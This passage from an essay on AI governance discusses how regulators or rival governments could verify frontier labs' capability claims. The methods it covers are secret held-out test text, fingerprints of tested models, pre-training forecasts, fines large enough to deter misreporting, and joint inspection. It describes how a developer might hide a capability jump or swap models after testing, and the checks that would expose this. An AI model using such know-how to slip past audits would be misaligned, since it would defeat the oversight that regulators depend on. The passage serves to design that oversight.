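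Someone with full access would still have to confirm that these were the company's strongest models and that the tests were fair. METR did its work at Anthropic's invitation. A regulator could not rely on invitations, because a company that expected a bad result could stop issuing them.

### What a shared reading would need

Checking pretraining loss first requires a body of text that no developer has seen. An independent keeper would collect it from several sources after the models' training data ended, and convert the losses to a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Because the developer won't share its model and the keeper can't share the text, they could run the test inside the company, on a computer the keeper controls, and release only the total.

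The keeper should also retire each batch of text after use, in case the developer has copied it. Changing batches reduces precision only slightly. Suppose a model's average loss varies from one text to another with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). With a batch of 10,000 texts, the standard error of the measured loss is 0.3 ÷ √10,000, or 0.003. If two models take different batches, the standard error of the difference is about 0.004, which is small compared with a fall of 0.05 a year. Testing the old model again on the new batch would remove most of that error.

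For a combined capability score, the companies would also need common rules on tools, computing budgets and retries. Whoever maintains the score should write some of the tasks and keep them secret. An auditor could record a cryptographic fingerprint of each tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and later use it to confirm that the company is still using the model that was tested.

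An outsider also needs access before the model is finished. METR's evidence at Anthropic included forecasts of a future model's metrics, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A regulator could require a developer to submit such a forecast before each large training run, then compare it with the saved checkpoints. To hide a jump in capability, a developer would have to submit a false forecast, and the small experiments used to make the real forecast would still be in its compute logs.

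The expected penalty for misreporting also has to exceed the gain. If a breach is worth $1 billion to a company and auditors catch one breach in five, the fine must exceed $5 billion to remove the incentive. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving the figures into financial disclosures or a law with serious penalties, since SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. They expect real liability to make executives and boards check their company's figures, which would also help with another risk they name, that staff might conceal something from the company's leaders.

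### Rival companies and rival states

A single government can impose all of this on the companies under its law. It can demand documents, protect employees who report cheating and apply the same test to every company. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's unredacted report. A law that applied to all of the companies would also help one that is willing to slow down only if others do. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic said in June 2026 it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also noted that Anthropic's published figures on its own progress were unaudited.

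OpenAI and Anthropic have so far not adopted a common dataset, a common limit or an adjudicator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling commitments it made under a White House Accord. Each company has published a loss curve measured on its own code, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, as oaoage reports. Kaplan writes that he is eager to collaborate on shared measures.

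No regulator can order rival states to open their laboratories. A foreign evaluator with an employee's access could learn the methods that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and a government would treat those as military secrets as well as commercial ones. Even from a bare score, a rival could work out how far ahead or behind it was. Two governments could each write half of the secret tests, run them on jointly inspected machines and release only whether a model was within the limit. That would protect the methods but would not reveal a stronger model trained at a site the inspectors had never seen.

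Rival states might therefore find it easier to count chips and inspect large data centers, even though compute is a poorer guide to capability. They would also have to prevent theft. Stein-Perlman objects to limits on models alone partly because better methods keep accumulating, and if China stole them, the US would probably end its limit suddenly. A measured breach could also end a limit suddenly. With an error of 2 ECI points per reading, detecting a developer 25% over the limit takes about two years even when both sides test honestly, and a government that suspected cheating might not wait that long.
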